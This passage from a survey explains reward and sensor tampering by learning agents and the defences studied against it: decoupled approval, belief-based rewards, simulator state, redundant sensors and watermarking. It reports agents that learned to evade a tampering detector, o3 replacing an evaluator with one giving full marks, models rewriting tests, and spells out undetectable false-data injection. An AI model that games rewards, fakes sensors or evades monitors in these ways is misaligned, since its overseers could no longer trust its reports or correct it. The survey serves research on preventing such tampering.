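which is negative when p is below 10%. A guard that rarely tampers will learn to do so even less, but one that often tampers will get worse. Uesato and colleagues suspected that something like this would protect agents that seldom try such actions, but left the proof to later work.

### Apples and movable blocks

To test decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues used a simulated 3D world described in *REALab* (2020). An agent collects apples, and the world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can change by pushing or throwing them. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

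| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty when a detector suspects tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
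| Feedback kept out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The better decoupled agent disturbed the blocks only as often as an agent does by accident, which is the rate in the last row. But most of the improvement came before decoupling, because an agent that seeks only immediate approval has no reason to go and find the blocks. It tampered only when it came across them while collecting apples. Decoupling might matter more in a task where the best route passes many chances to tamper.

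The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. But the agent in the second row, which trained against the detector, learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval came from a simulated user, a network that had already learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. A real user would find it harder to score actions that nobody carried out. Training also took around 100 million steps, far more than people could score. The researchers ran most methods only twice, though the two runs gave similar results.

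### What carries over to language models

RLHF, as Wen and colleagues describe it, already includes part of the first design. The reward model stays fixed while the language model trains against it, so the language model can't gain by changing the minds of raters who have already given their ratings. But the reward model has learned what impresses raters as well as what is right. If developers then collect ratings of the new outputs and train again, anything that swayed the raters also affects the next round of training. Williams and colleagues ran this loop with users in their experiment, and Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems.

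The other designs have had less realistic tests. Everitt and colleagues worked through uninfluenceable learning in a gridworld, and in 2021 they still described practical, scalable algorithms as the next step. Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on agents collecting apples, not on language models.

Decoupled approval also fits chatbots poorly. It separates the action that might corrupt the rater from the action the rater scores, but when a person rates a written answer, the answer is both. A misleading argument raises its own score without raising the scores of other answers, and the proof assumes that this kind of corruption doesn't happen. The method suits an agent that carries out some actions and describes others for approval, provided the descriptions don't mislead the rater.

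## Does defining utility over the modelled world remove the reason to fool sensors?

An agent can feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this possibility abstractly as a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the world and can replace anything the agent observes. With each action, the agent sends the box a short program, and the box shows the agent the program's output. In the vault example, the box would amount to an endless supply of photographs to put in front of the camera lens.

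### Who would use the box?

Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of idealised learner, which differ in what they want:

- A reinforcement learner wants reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeker wants its observations to show success as soon as possible, and its utility halves with each step of delay. If the box can fake success in 3 steps and honest work takes 10, the agent uses the box once it gives more than a 1 in 128 chance that there is one.
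- A prediction-seeker wants to predict its next observation, so it has the box show something monotonous.
- A knowledge-seeker wants observations that rule out as many theories about the world as possible. The box can show it only what its own program produces, which teaches it little, so it does not use the box consistently.

The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain about the box either. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward from honest work if it does. Using the box earns at least p per step. Honest work earns at most pr + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that it would bring full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

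p > 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.6, that is a probability of 71%, and exploring can bring p as close to 1 as needed. Ring and Orseau argue for most of this rather than fully proving it.

The reinforcement learner can fake its reward and still observe everything else, but the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to block their own view of the world. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learner with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

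### Utility over histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reward maximisers would pursue goals that conflict with people's. One alternative, which Dewey called observation-utility maximisation, replaces the reward signal with the agent's own utility function, which scores the history of its actions and observations.

This doesn't help if the function looks only at observations, because the box can supply any observations. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post about a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, objects that even a function of the whole history depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is going on outside. That is slightly overstated, because the history also records the agent's actions. A utility function could give a low score to any history in which the guard taped something over the lens and then saw a diamond.

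Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function of the history exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, the function could reward the agent only if it moves one step up, one step right, and then stops. But a designer who could write that function could program the plan directly. A useful function would have to identify success however the agent achieved it, even when the agent can affect the function's inputs.

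### Utility over the model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent first infer a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the state of that model. Hibbard's motivating example is a pair of dogs, presumably resting in the kitchen. Their owner cares whether they are happy but can't see or hear them, so the owner judges this from a mental model. Watching a film doesn't change that judgement, because the owner knows the film is make-believe.

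For the vault, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = P(diamond in vault | h)

Suppose, as before, that the diamond is safe 90% of the time if the guard patrols and 50% of the time if it tapes up a photograph instead.

| Plan | Chance that the screen shows a diamond | Chance that the vault holds it | Utility from the screen | Utility from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
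| Tape up a photograph | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the second plan, the guard predicts a 50% chance that the screen will show a diamond while the vault is empty. That outcome is worth 1 to a guard that scores the screen and 0 to one that scores the modelled vault. Even if the guard that scores the modelled vault had time for both jobs, the photograph would add nothing to the 0.9 from patrolling. It could also do harm by hiding a theft that the guard might otherwise report to the police.

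The calculation works only if the guard's model includes the photograph. Suppose the guard forgets that it covered the lens and treats the picture as genuine. The camera shows a diamond 10% of the time when the vault is empty, so the guard's belief rises from 50% to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

This is slightly higher than the 0.9 the guard can expect from patrolling, so if it foresaw its own forgetfulness and scored plans by what it would later believe, it would choose the photograph. Hibbard therefore insists that utility depend on actions as well as observations. Otherwise, the agent can't take into account that an action has cut off its view.

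### Hibbard's example

Hibbard tested the idea on a tiny world with three hidden on-off variables, which mostly cycle through a fixed sequence of seven states. At each step, there is a 1% chance that one of them flips and disrupts the sequence. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations, which gives it a delusion box.

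While the agent watches, it can always work out the third variable, because that variable repeats the value one of the visible variables had a step earlier. In the box, it has to extrapolate from the last thing it saw. Under this world's rules, its guess would be right only 72% of the time after about 70 steps, and eventually no more often than a coin toss. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model does not use the box.

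The proof covers only this example, and Hibbard acknowledges that the paper doesn't establish the result for a broad class of agents. The agent has a reason to keep looking because there is a 1% chance of a disruption. In a perfectly predictable world, it would have no reason to look once it had learned the rules, but it would also gain nothing by fooling itself.

Yampolskiy surveyed such proposals in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain capability. Later work has narrowed the disagreement by spelling out what a model-based design must assume.

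### Rewards read from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues turned Hibbard's proposal into what they call belief-based rewards. An agent that plans has a predictive model, which forecasts future observations from past ones and from its actions. The model summarises the relevant past in a belief state B, such as a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function then takes B as its input instead of the latest observation:

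Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θᴿ)

The camera's picture still affects the reward, because it affects the agent's belief. The protection therefore comes from the agent discounting a picture it knows it has faked, not from a missing arrow in the diagram.

The predictive model is now a possible target for tampering. One model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might write the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would then reward the agent for losing the diamond. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways for the agent to plan around such changes, which parallel their two versions of current-reward-function optimisation:

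- An agent that takes future changes into account may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It might resist an update that would improve its understanding of the vault. It could also accept the update and make sure that the reward function changes to match.
- An agent that plans as if it will always use its present model has no instrumental goal to influence later models.

Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that nothing in the outside world responds to it directly.

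An agent that leaves its predictive model alone may still fail at the task. The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it is making progress. The gridworld meets the second condition because the agent starts with a clear view, and all the fake diamonds disappear if it tries to add a fifth. Keeping track of real diamonds helps a model predict future observations, since those diamonds may come back into view.

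The incentive to tamper also depends on how the reward function scores uncertainty. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the guard is at least 95% sure that the diamond is there, and 0 otherwise. After patrolling, the guard is 90% sure. Looking through a clear camera will raise this to 99% or lower it to zero, and the chance of seeing a diamond is 91%, so the expected reward is 0.91 for looking and 0 for not looking. But if the threshold is 85%, the guard already gets the full reward without looking. Looking can only lower its reward, so it does better to cover the lens. The guard then has a reason to tamper even though it has no false beliefs. Making the reward proportional to the guard's confidence would remove that reason.

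### Finding the diamond in the model

A designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests starting with specifications, such as a name, a description or some photographs, which the agent later matches to something in the model. In the three-variable world, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which identifies a single variable only if exactly one is hidden. For a utility function that depends on whether John Smith is healthy, the agent has to find both the man and his health in its model. Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but doesn't describe them.

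The match can also change as the agent learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a utility function defined on a learned model must depend on the agent's whole history, because the model does. A guard might begin with a model in which a diamond is a shiny object on a plinth, and later learn about glass replicas and laboratory-grown stones. Something must then determine which of these the original specification covers. Hibbard has the agent only learn for an initial period before switching to its real utility function, but accepts that in many real settings it would have to keep learning afterwards.

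If the specification ends up being "shiny object on a plinth", the guard can sell the diamond and put a piece of glass in its place. The guard correctly believes that the object is glass, but the reward function still scores that belief as success. Everitt and colleagues describe this as gaming the reward function by entering belief states that it misinterprets. They add that the error can at least be corrected in principle, because an agent that leaves its predictive model alone will keep representing the same situation in the same way.

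The problem is harder when the model contains nothing that corresponds to V. Suppose a photograph permanently covers the lens and nobody will ever open the vault. "The diamond is there" and "the diamond is gone" then predict the same future pictures. Training a model to predict pictures therefore doesn't reward it for distinguishing the two claims, just as Cohen's agent could not use its past rewards to distinguish the proximal and distal hypotheses.

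*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than self-deception. For example, someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a fair point about mistakes the agent would want to correct, but the agent has no motive to correct a match between "diamond" and "glass", because by its own utility function nothing has gone wrong.

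### What capable agents must know

There is better evidence that a capable agent has some world model over which utility could be defined. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a world model can be reconstructed from the behaviour of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-stage goals.

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose the diamond survives a night's patrol 90% of the time. A researcher gives the guard a goal that it can meet either by pressing the left button and having the diamond survive at most k of the next 100 patrols, or by pressing the right button and having it survive more than k. A competent guard presses the right button when k is small and the left when k is large. The value of k at which it switches, around 90, reveals the survival probability that its behaviour relies on.

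If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, on goals with up to n stages, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 4.5 percentage points when n = 101 and 0.45 when n = 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

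They also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. The myopic designs that reduce the incentive to tamper may therefore leave less of a model from which to compute a belief-based reward.

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, so the diamond could never be hidden from it. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes that assumption and also allows agents that act partly at random. But the agent must still be good at achieving goals about the real states, such as keeping the diamond in the vault. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the guard that most needs checking, one that has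 learned only to produce good pictures.

Both theorems also recover probabilities for states that the researcher can already name in a goal. They don't show where a neural network represents the diamond, or whether the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

### Rewards from a language model's features

In February 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tried a practical method related to belief-based rewards (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026, *Features as Rewards*). They wanted the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked Gemma's claims with web searches, and the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to reproduce Gemini's verdicts.

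One pair of probes finds claims in Gemma's answers and flags those that are probably false. Gemma then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim. Another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections, and this score is part of the reward.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
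|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without help | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with individual false claims | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in what the model writes unaided. The largest part doesn't depend entirely on training, since *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, reports that inserted corrections give the untrained model a 24.9% reduction. The trained model made about 63 checkable claims per answer, the same as before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

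The probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text, so the model in training cannot raise its score by rearranging its own internal activity. But the reward then depends on how the frozen copy represents the text, rather than on the trained model's beliefs. Here V is whether the correction is right, M is the probe's score, and C includes the frozen copy. The trained model could still learn to write false corrections that the copy represents as true. Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probes, though they accept that more training might change this. Their final evaluation also used Gemini with the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels, so any consistent error by Gemini would affect both. They checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

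In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, several critics of the method argue that training against any tool for reading a model eventually ruins the tool, because the model learns to encode the same bad thoughts in a form the tool misses. One commenter replies that human compassion seems to work like a belief-based reward. People feel it when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, and it doesn't fade with age. The comparison suggests that a stable design may exist, but nobody knows how to build the human version into an AI system.

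In Goodfire's results, the probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original after 360 training steps, which is some evidence against the critics' prediction. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* treats a frozen probe as less worrying than one that developers retrain every 100 steps or so, because repeated retraining could produce a model whose internal activity no probe can easily read. However, a frozen probe can't follow a model whose concepts change as it learns. According to the post, developers could probably train a fresh probe after training against a frozen one, but researchers still need to test this.

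## Do rewards read from a simulator's true state avoid the problem?

A belief-based reward works only if its designer can find where the agent's model represents the diamond. In a simulator, the designer can look up the diamond's position, because the program stores every object's position and uses it to compute what happens next. Robotics researchers call this information privileged state. A reward computed from it doesn't depend on a camera during training, but the agent may still learn behavior that works only in the simulator.

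### Taking the camera out of the graph

*Echo* (2026), which describes a method for training robots from images, separates the privileged state s from the observations o, such as camera images, which are all that the finished policy will have. Training maximises the expected total, with later steps counting for less, of

R(sₜ, π(oₜ))

where π(oₜ) is the action that the policy π chooses after observing oₜ. The policy depends on the camera but the reward does not.

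When the reward comes from a camera, the vault's diagram has one path to it through V and another through C. If the reward program in a simulated vault reads the diamond's position directly, the picture M drops out and so does the path through C:

A → V → R

The guard can still change the camera, but this now affects the reward only through what the guard sees (O) and does next (A′):

A → C → O → A′ → V → R

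Under Everitt and colleagues' rule about observations, the only reason the guard could now have to influence the picture is to learn more from it. Wiping the lens can help the guard protect the diamond, but covering it earns no reward and keeps the guard from seeing. The path-specific objective couldn't distinguish between these two actions.

The robot claw that fooled its raters in 2017 was also simulated. A program with access to the positions could have checked whether the object rose with the claw, so hovering in front of the camera would have earned no reward. But the researchers were testing whether a system could learn from people watching video, so they had to improve the view instead. They added thick white lines as depth cues, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*.

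*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that, on eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' own reward functions. On one task, the human feedback worked better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hand-written reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful. A designer who knows every position exactly may still not know which positions to reward, as the block-flipping robot also showed.

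Outside a simulator, the reward often comes from a learned model that scores camera images. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot policy trained to open a drawer with rewards from one such model, Robometer. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. Training replaces low-scoring attempts with higher-scoring ones, and an attempt on the wrong object can outscore other failures even if it scores lower than a success. The same thing happened with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

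A program that read the drawer's position would not have rewarded movement of another object. The repair in *CriticHack* works similarly. It puts back every object that the instruction didn't name, redraws the images, and scores them again. This removed the effect without human labels.

### Training on the state, acting on sensors

Real robots have no access to privileged state, so researchers use it in training and then deploy a policy that doesn't need it. In *VIRAL*, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) did this with a humanoid robot that walks between two tables, puts down one object, picks up another and turns around.

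They first trained a "teacher" policy in simulation, which received the positions of the objects and tables as well as being rewarded on them. Two of its rewards were

walking: exp(−4(d − 0.45)²)

lifting: min(h, 0.15)

where d is the distance in metres from the robot to the object it should pick up, and h is the object's height above the table. The walking reward is 1 at a distance of 45 cm and 0.37 at 95 cm. The lifting reward stops growing at 15 cm. Neither depends on an image.

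The task was too long for the teacher to learn from scratch, so the researchers recorded 200 demonstrations of a person controlling the robot in the simulator and started each practice attempt from a moment in one of them. The teacher's success rate reached nearly 95% with these starting points and stayed below 10% without them.

A "student" policy then learned to copy the teacher from colour images and the robot's readings of its own body. Training minimised

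‖teacher's action − student's action‖²

over situations that arose while either policy was in control, so the student also practised recovering from its own mistakes. A misleading image couldn't improve the student's score, because the teacher's action came from the true state. To prepare the student for real cameras, the researchers varied the lighting, materials, camera position, image quality and delays. They also adjusted the simulated hand and camera to match the real ones.

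The student then controlled the real robot with no further training. The table compares it with two people who operated the same robot remotely.

| Who controlled the robot | Success rate | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Student policy | 92% (54 of 59) | 20.2 seconds |
| Expert with over 1,000 hours' practice | 100% | 21.4 seconds |
| Person with about an hour's practice | 73% | much slower |

Other systems use no teacher and instead give the privileged state to a critic, which estimates during training how well the policy is doing. The critic in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) receives object positions that a real robot couldn't measure reliably. Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, was trained the same way, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026). In matches in April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players but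 lost to both professionals, according to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026.

Transfer to real sensors doesn't always work this well. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a robot hand succeeded in 17 of 25 real grasping trials, though the policy had never trained in simulation with that combination of arm and hand. In *Morphometric Imitation*, Sadjadpour, He and colleagues (2026) succeeded in 89.3% of 300 trials with a different hand.

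### The simulated state is also a proxy

If V is the state of the real vault, the position of a simulated diamond is only a proxy for it. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) accordingly treats the simulator's reward as a model of the real one. The policy affects both worlds, but neither world affects the other:

π → simulated state → R

π → real state

This makes the simulated state a proxy that shares a cause with the goal, as a barometer reading does with a storm. A policy that exploits a mistake in the simulator can raise its reward without achieving anything in reality.

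A policy sometimes relies on a simulator's error by accident. The simulator for Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so some shots that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Sony AI discovered this only when stronger opponents made the robot play harder shots. Engineers can reduce such errors by measuring the real machine. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, built models of each joint's movement and delay into Ace's simulator.

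Training can also lead agents to exploit a simulator's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Each team pursued the goal its designers had set, but by means that no real player could use.

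In another of their cases, agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own AI then took over and fought well. The researchers saw the rewards rising and thought training was going as planned until they watched the agents play.

Better physics makes such mistakes rarer, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it can't eliminate them in general. The paper calls two models of the world exploitable if one ranks policy X above policy Y and the other ranks Y above X. It shows that when the agent can vary its policy continuously, a simulator must reverse the true order of some pair of policies, unless it ranks every policy exactly as reality does or ranks them all equal. This holds even among only the policies that are close to the best.

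The theorem counts even tiny reversals, and it doesn't show that training will find them. A second result limits their size. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probability for any possible next event is never off by more than δ. No reversal can then exceed ε in both worlds as long as the agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it cares about, is at most

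H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step, and δ = 0.01, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. Extending the horizon to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so the simulator must be a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about ten times further ahead. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, but a robot's movements are continuous.

### Simulators learned from data

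Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen next. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that agents should do most of their training in these learned world models when real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. A learned model can pick up important features of the real world that hand-written simulators often miss. But the learned model's "true state" is a prediction, and the reward may be one too, as when a vision-language model rates a generated video of a robot.

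In an early example recounted by Dharna and colleagues, an agent had to avoid fireballs in a learned version of the game Doom. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and could even make a fireball vanish as it formed. None of this worked in the real game. The agent also had access to the internal state of the network that simulated the game, which made weaknesses easier to find.

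The same problem appeared when Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to lift a box (*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, 2026). Their world model predicted camera images, and another learned component judged whether those images looked like a successful lift. One policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the predicted box teleported into its grasp. In another case, the predicted box slid towards a distant hand.

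To correct the model, the researchers ran these policies on the real robot, recorded what happened and trained the model on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 out of 10 attempts. The same general method succeeded in 9 out of 10 attempts at pushing a T-shaped object into place, and in 90% of attempts by a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal.

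This repair brings real cameras back into the process. The model learns how boxes behave from recordings that the policy helps produce, so a policy that could make failures look like successes on camera would corrupt the next version of the model. *HaWMPO* (2026) proposes another safeguard, in which a separate network estimates how reliable each predicted sequence is and training accounts for that estimate. An agent might learn to evade this network too, just as the apple-collecting agent learned to evade its tampering detector.

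### What the agent can reach

Xue and colleagues' robot had no incentive to fake a reward once it left the simulator, because it had stopped learning. If it kept learning in the real world, someone would have to measure the height of real objects, probably with cameras, and the path through C would exist again.

Training in a simulator closes off some routes to the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment that evolved real electronic circuits to produce a steady signal. One winning circuit instead used its wiring as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. That would have been impossible in a simulator without radio waves. But a simulator is a program, and the Super Mario bug shows that moves inside a game can sometimes run arbitrary code outside its rules. A simulated robot that can only send commands to its joints would need a bug of this kind to reach the reward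 program. It is less safe to assume that a more capable agent won't find one.

A coding agent may not need a bug to tamper with its reward, because its job already involves writing files and running commands. Software is easier to check than a robot's work in one respect, because the checker can run the same program that people will use, with no gap between simulation and reality. But if the agent can write to the checker's files, it can change the result directly, as models do when they rewrite their tests.

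Moving the checker to another machine helps, but the checker still has to run the agent's program, which can interfere with the check from inside, for example by making every comparison succeed. It is safer to run the program in isolation and compare its output somewhere the program can't reach. Yang describes another possibility, a learned model that predicts the result of running code without running it. The agent's code then couldn't interfere with the checker, but the reward would depend on a prediction, so the agent could learn to write code that the model wrongly predicts will work.

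## Can a capable agent fake every sensor at once?

An owner who can't put a sensor entirely out of an agent's reach can install more sensors. Ten instruments that measure the same thing should agree, so an agent that wants to hide a missing diamond has to fool all of them. Suppose it has a 90% chance of fooling each one, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Its chance of fooling all ten is

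0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

A failed attempt to fake every sensor may also leave evidence. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that hacks only one of two cameras, so the two videos contradict each other. If the AI works honestly but a robber still takes the diamond, every sensor shows that it is gone. Developers may be able to use contradictions between sensors to train tampering detectors, although a contradiction doesn't reveal whether the agent or an outsider did the tampering.

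### Shared weak points

The 35% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. If all ten signals travel through one cable, and the agent has a 90% chance of taking over the cable, its chance of fooling the owner is back to 90%. A shared clock, display or human reader can have the same effect. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components that should back each other up. A failed attack on the cable also leaves less evidence, because all ten sensors still agree.

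In the Python vault, all three checks report through Python's print function, so code that replaces it can affect all three at once. OpenAI's o3 also had only one thing to fake when it replaced METR's evaluator with one that always gave full marks.

*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) recounts two industrial cases. In 2003, the Slammer worm disabled the safety monitoring systems at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, although nobody had designed it to attack the plant. In 2010, the Stuxnet worm took over computers that controlled centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment facility. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges tore themselves apart. The replay fooled both the alarm software and the control room staff.

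Redundancy also becomes less useful against a more capable agent, even when the sensors share no weak point. If the agent has a 90% chance of fooling each sensor, the owner needs 22 sensors to keep the chance of it fooling all of them below 10%. At 99% the owner needs 230, and at 99.9% more than 2,300.

### False readings that fit the model

Electricity grids have many more meters than they strictly need, and control centres use the surplus to look for bad readings. They want to know the grid's state, such as the voltage angles at different points, which they estimate from measured power flows. In a common approximation,

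z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is measurement error. A computer finds x̂, the state that best fits the readings, and raises an alarm if the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, the overall mismatch, exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the full version of a 2009 conference paper, prove that this check has a blind spot. Suppose an attacker chooses any false change c in the state and adds Hc to the readings. The best estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual is

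‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

which is exactly what it was before. For example, take three meters that read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with true values x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5.

| What the attacker changes | Readings | Best estimate of x₁ and x₂ | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3, 5, 8 | 3, 5 | 0 |
| Adds 3 to the first meter | 6, 5, 8 | 5, 4 | 1.73 |
| Adds 3 to the first and third meters | 6, 5, 11 | 6, 5 | 0 |

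The readings in the second row are inconsistent, because 6 and 5 don't add up to 8. Those in the third row describe a grid that could exist, so they pass the check. A consistency check can catch only readings that contradict its model of the world. It also has to tolerate ordinary measurement errors, so an attacker can introduce small inconsistencies without being detected. With an alarm threshold of 1, the attacker could raise the first meter's reading by as much as 1.7 without changing the others.

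With m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a hidden change. If there are three meters and two state variables, any two meters are enough. An attacker who can choose which meters to alter may need far fewer than this rule suggests, because most meters depend on only a few nearby state variables. Altering four meters was enough to create some hidden error in all five standard test grids that Liu and colleagues simulated. The largest grid had 1,122 meters, and shifting any chosen state variable by a chosen amount took at most 27 of them. Working out the changes took less than two seconds.

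Gaining access is much harder than doing the calculation. The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often, and alter meters that may be in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. Still, *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which such an attack biased a state-of-the-art estimator by more than 50% without setting off its alarm.

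### Protecting a few sensors

The owner can use the same mathematics to work out which meters to protect. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a "basic" set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set has as many meters as there are state variables, which Bi and Zhang say could mean several hundred in a large grid.

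An owner who can't do that can protect the most important variables first. Bi and Zhang prove that a set of protected meters defends a variable if and only if those meters alone determine it. In the three-meter example, protecting the first meter defends x₁, but the attacker can still falsify x₂ by changing the other two. Protecting only the third meter defends neither variable, because the attacker can raise x₁ and lower x₂ by the same amount.

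The vault's owner cares about a single variable, so one sensor could be enough if the agent can't tamper with it and only a diamond can produce the right reading. Seals and signed data can help prevent tampering. The pressure plate doesn't meet the second condition, because a rock of the right weight produces the same reading as the diamond.

### Secrets and surprise

An attacker also needs to know H. Bi and Zhang (2014) propose keeping some information about the grid secret instead of securing its meters. Suppose the third meter reads 1.2x₁ + x₂, but the attacker thinks it reads x₁ + x₂. If the attacker adds 3 to both the first and third meters, the third will read 0.6 too low. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) varies hidden parameters over time, so that attackers can't easily work out the system by watching it.

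The timing of a measurement can be secret too. If the owner opens the vault during a random 5% of hours, an agent that has to hide a theft for 30 hours has a 21% chance of going undetected. The unannounced visits in Rajasthan also relied on secret timing.

Another defence adds a secret random signal, called a watermark, to the process that the sensors measure. Satchidanandan and Kumar analyse a machine whose state x changes according to

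x[t+1] = ax[t] + bu[t] + w[t+1]

where u is the control input and w is random noise. A dishonest sensor that knows a, b and the input doesn't need to look at the machine at all. It can simulate one, invent the noise and report the result, and no statistical test will expose it.

Now let the controller add a secret random number e to each input. Suppose that b = 1 and that e and w each have a variance of 1. The controller compares each reading with what it would have predicted without the secret signal:

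- If the sensor is honest, the difference is e + w, which has a variance of 2. Subtracting e leaves a variance of 1.
- If the sensor invents noise with a variance of 2, it passes the first test. But its noise has nothing to do with e, so subtracting e raises the variance to 3.

To pass both tests, the sensor's reports must contain e, which the sensor can get only from the real machine. It can't separate e from w in what it measures, so distorting one also distorts the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that even if all the sensors are dishonest and collude, the distortion they add can go undetected only if its average power is zero. The proof assumes that the controller is honest, the signal stays secret, and the machine follows a known linear model with suitable noise. The result concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't rule out brief false reports.

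### How well watermarks work

*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) compared four kinds of detector. They performed similarly on the paper's measure of what an attacker can do without raising an alarm, but on a real system, only watermarking could detect one class of attacks.

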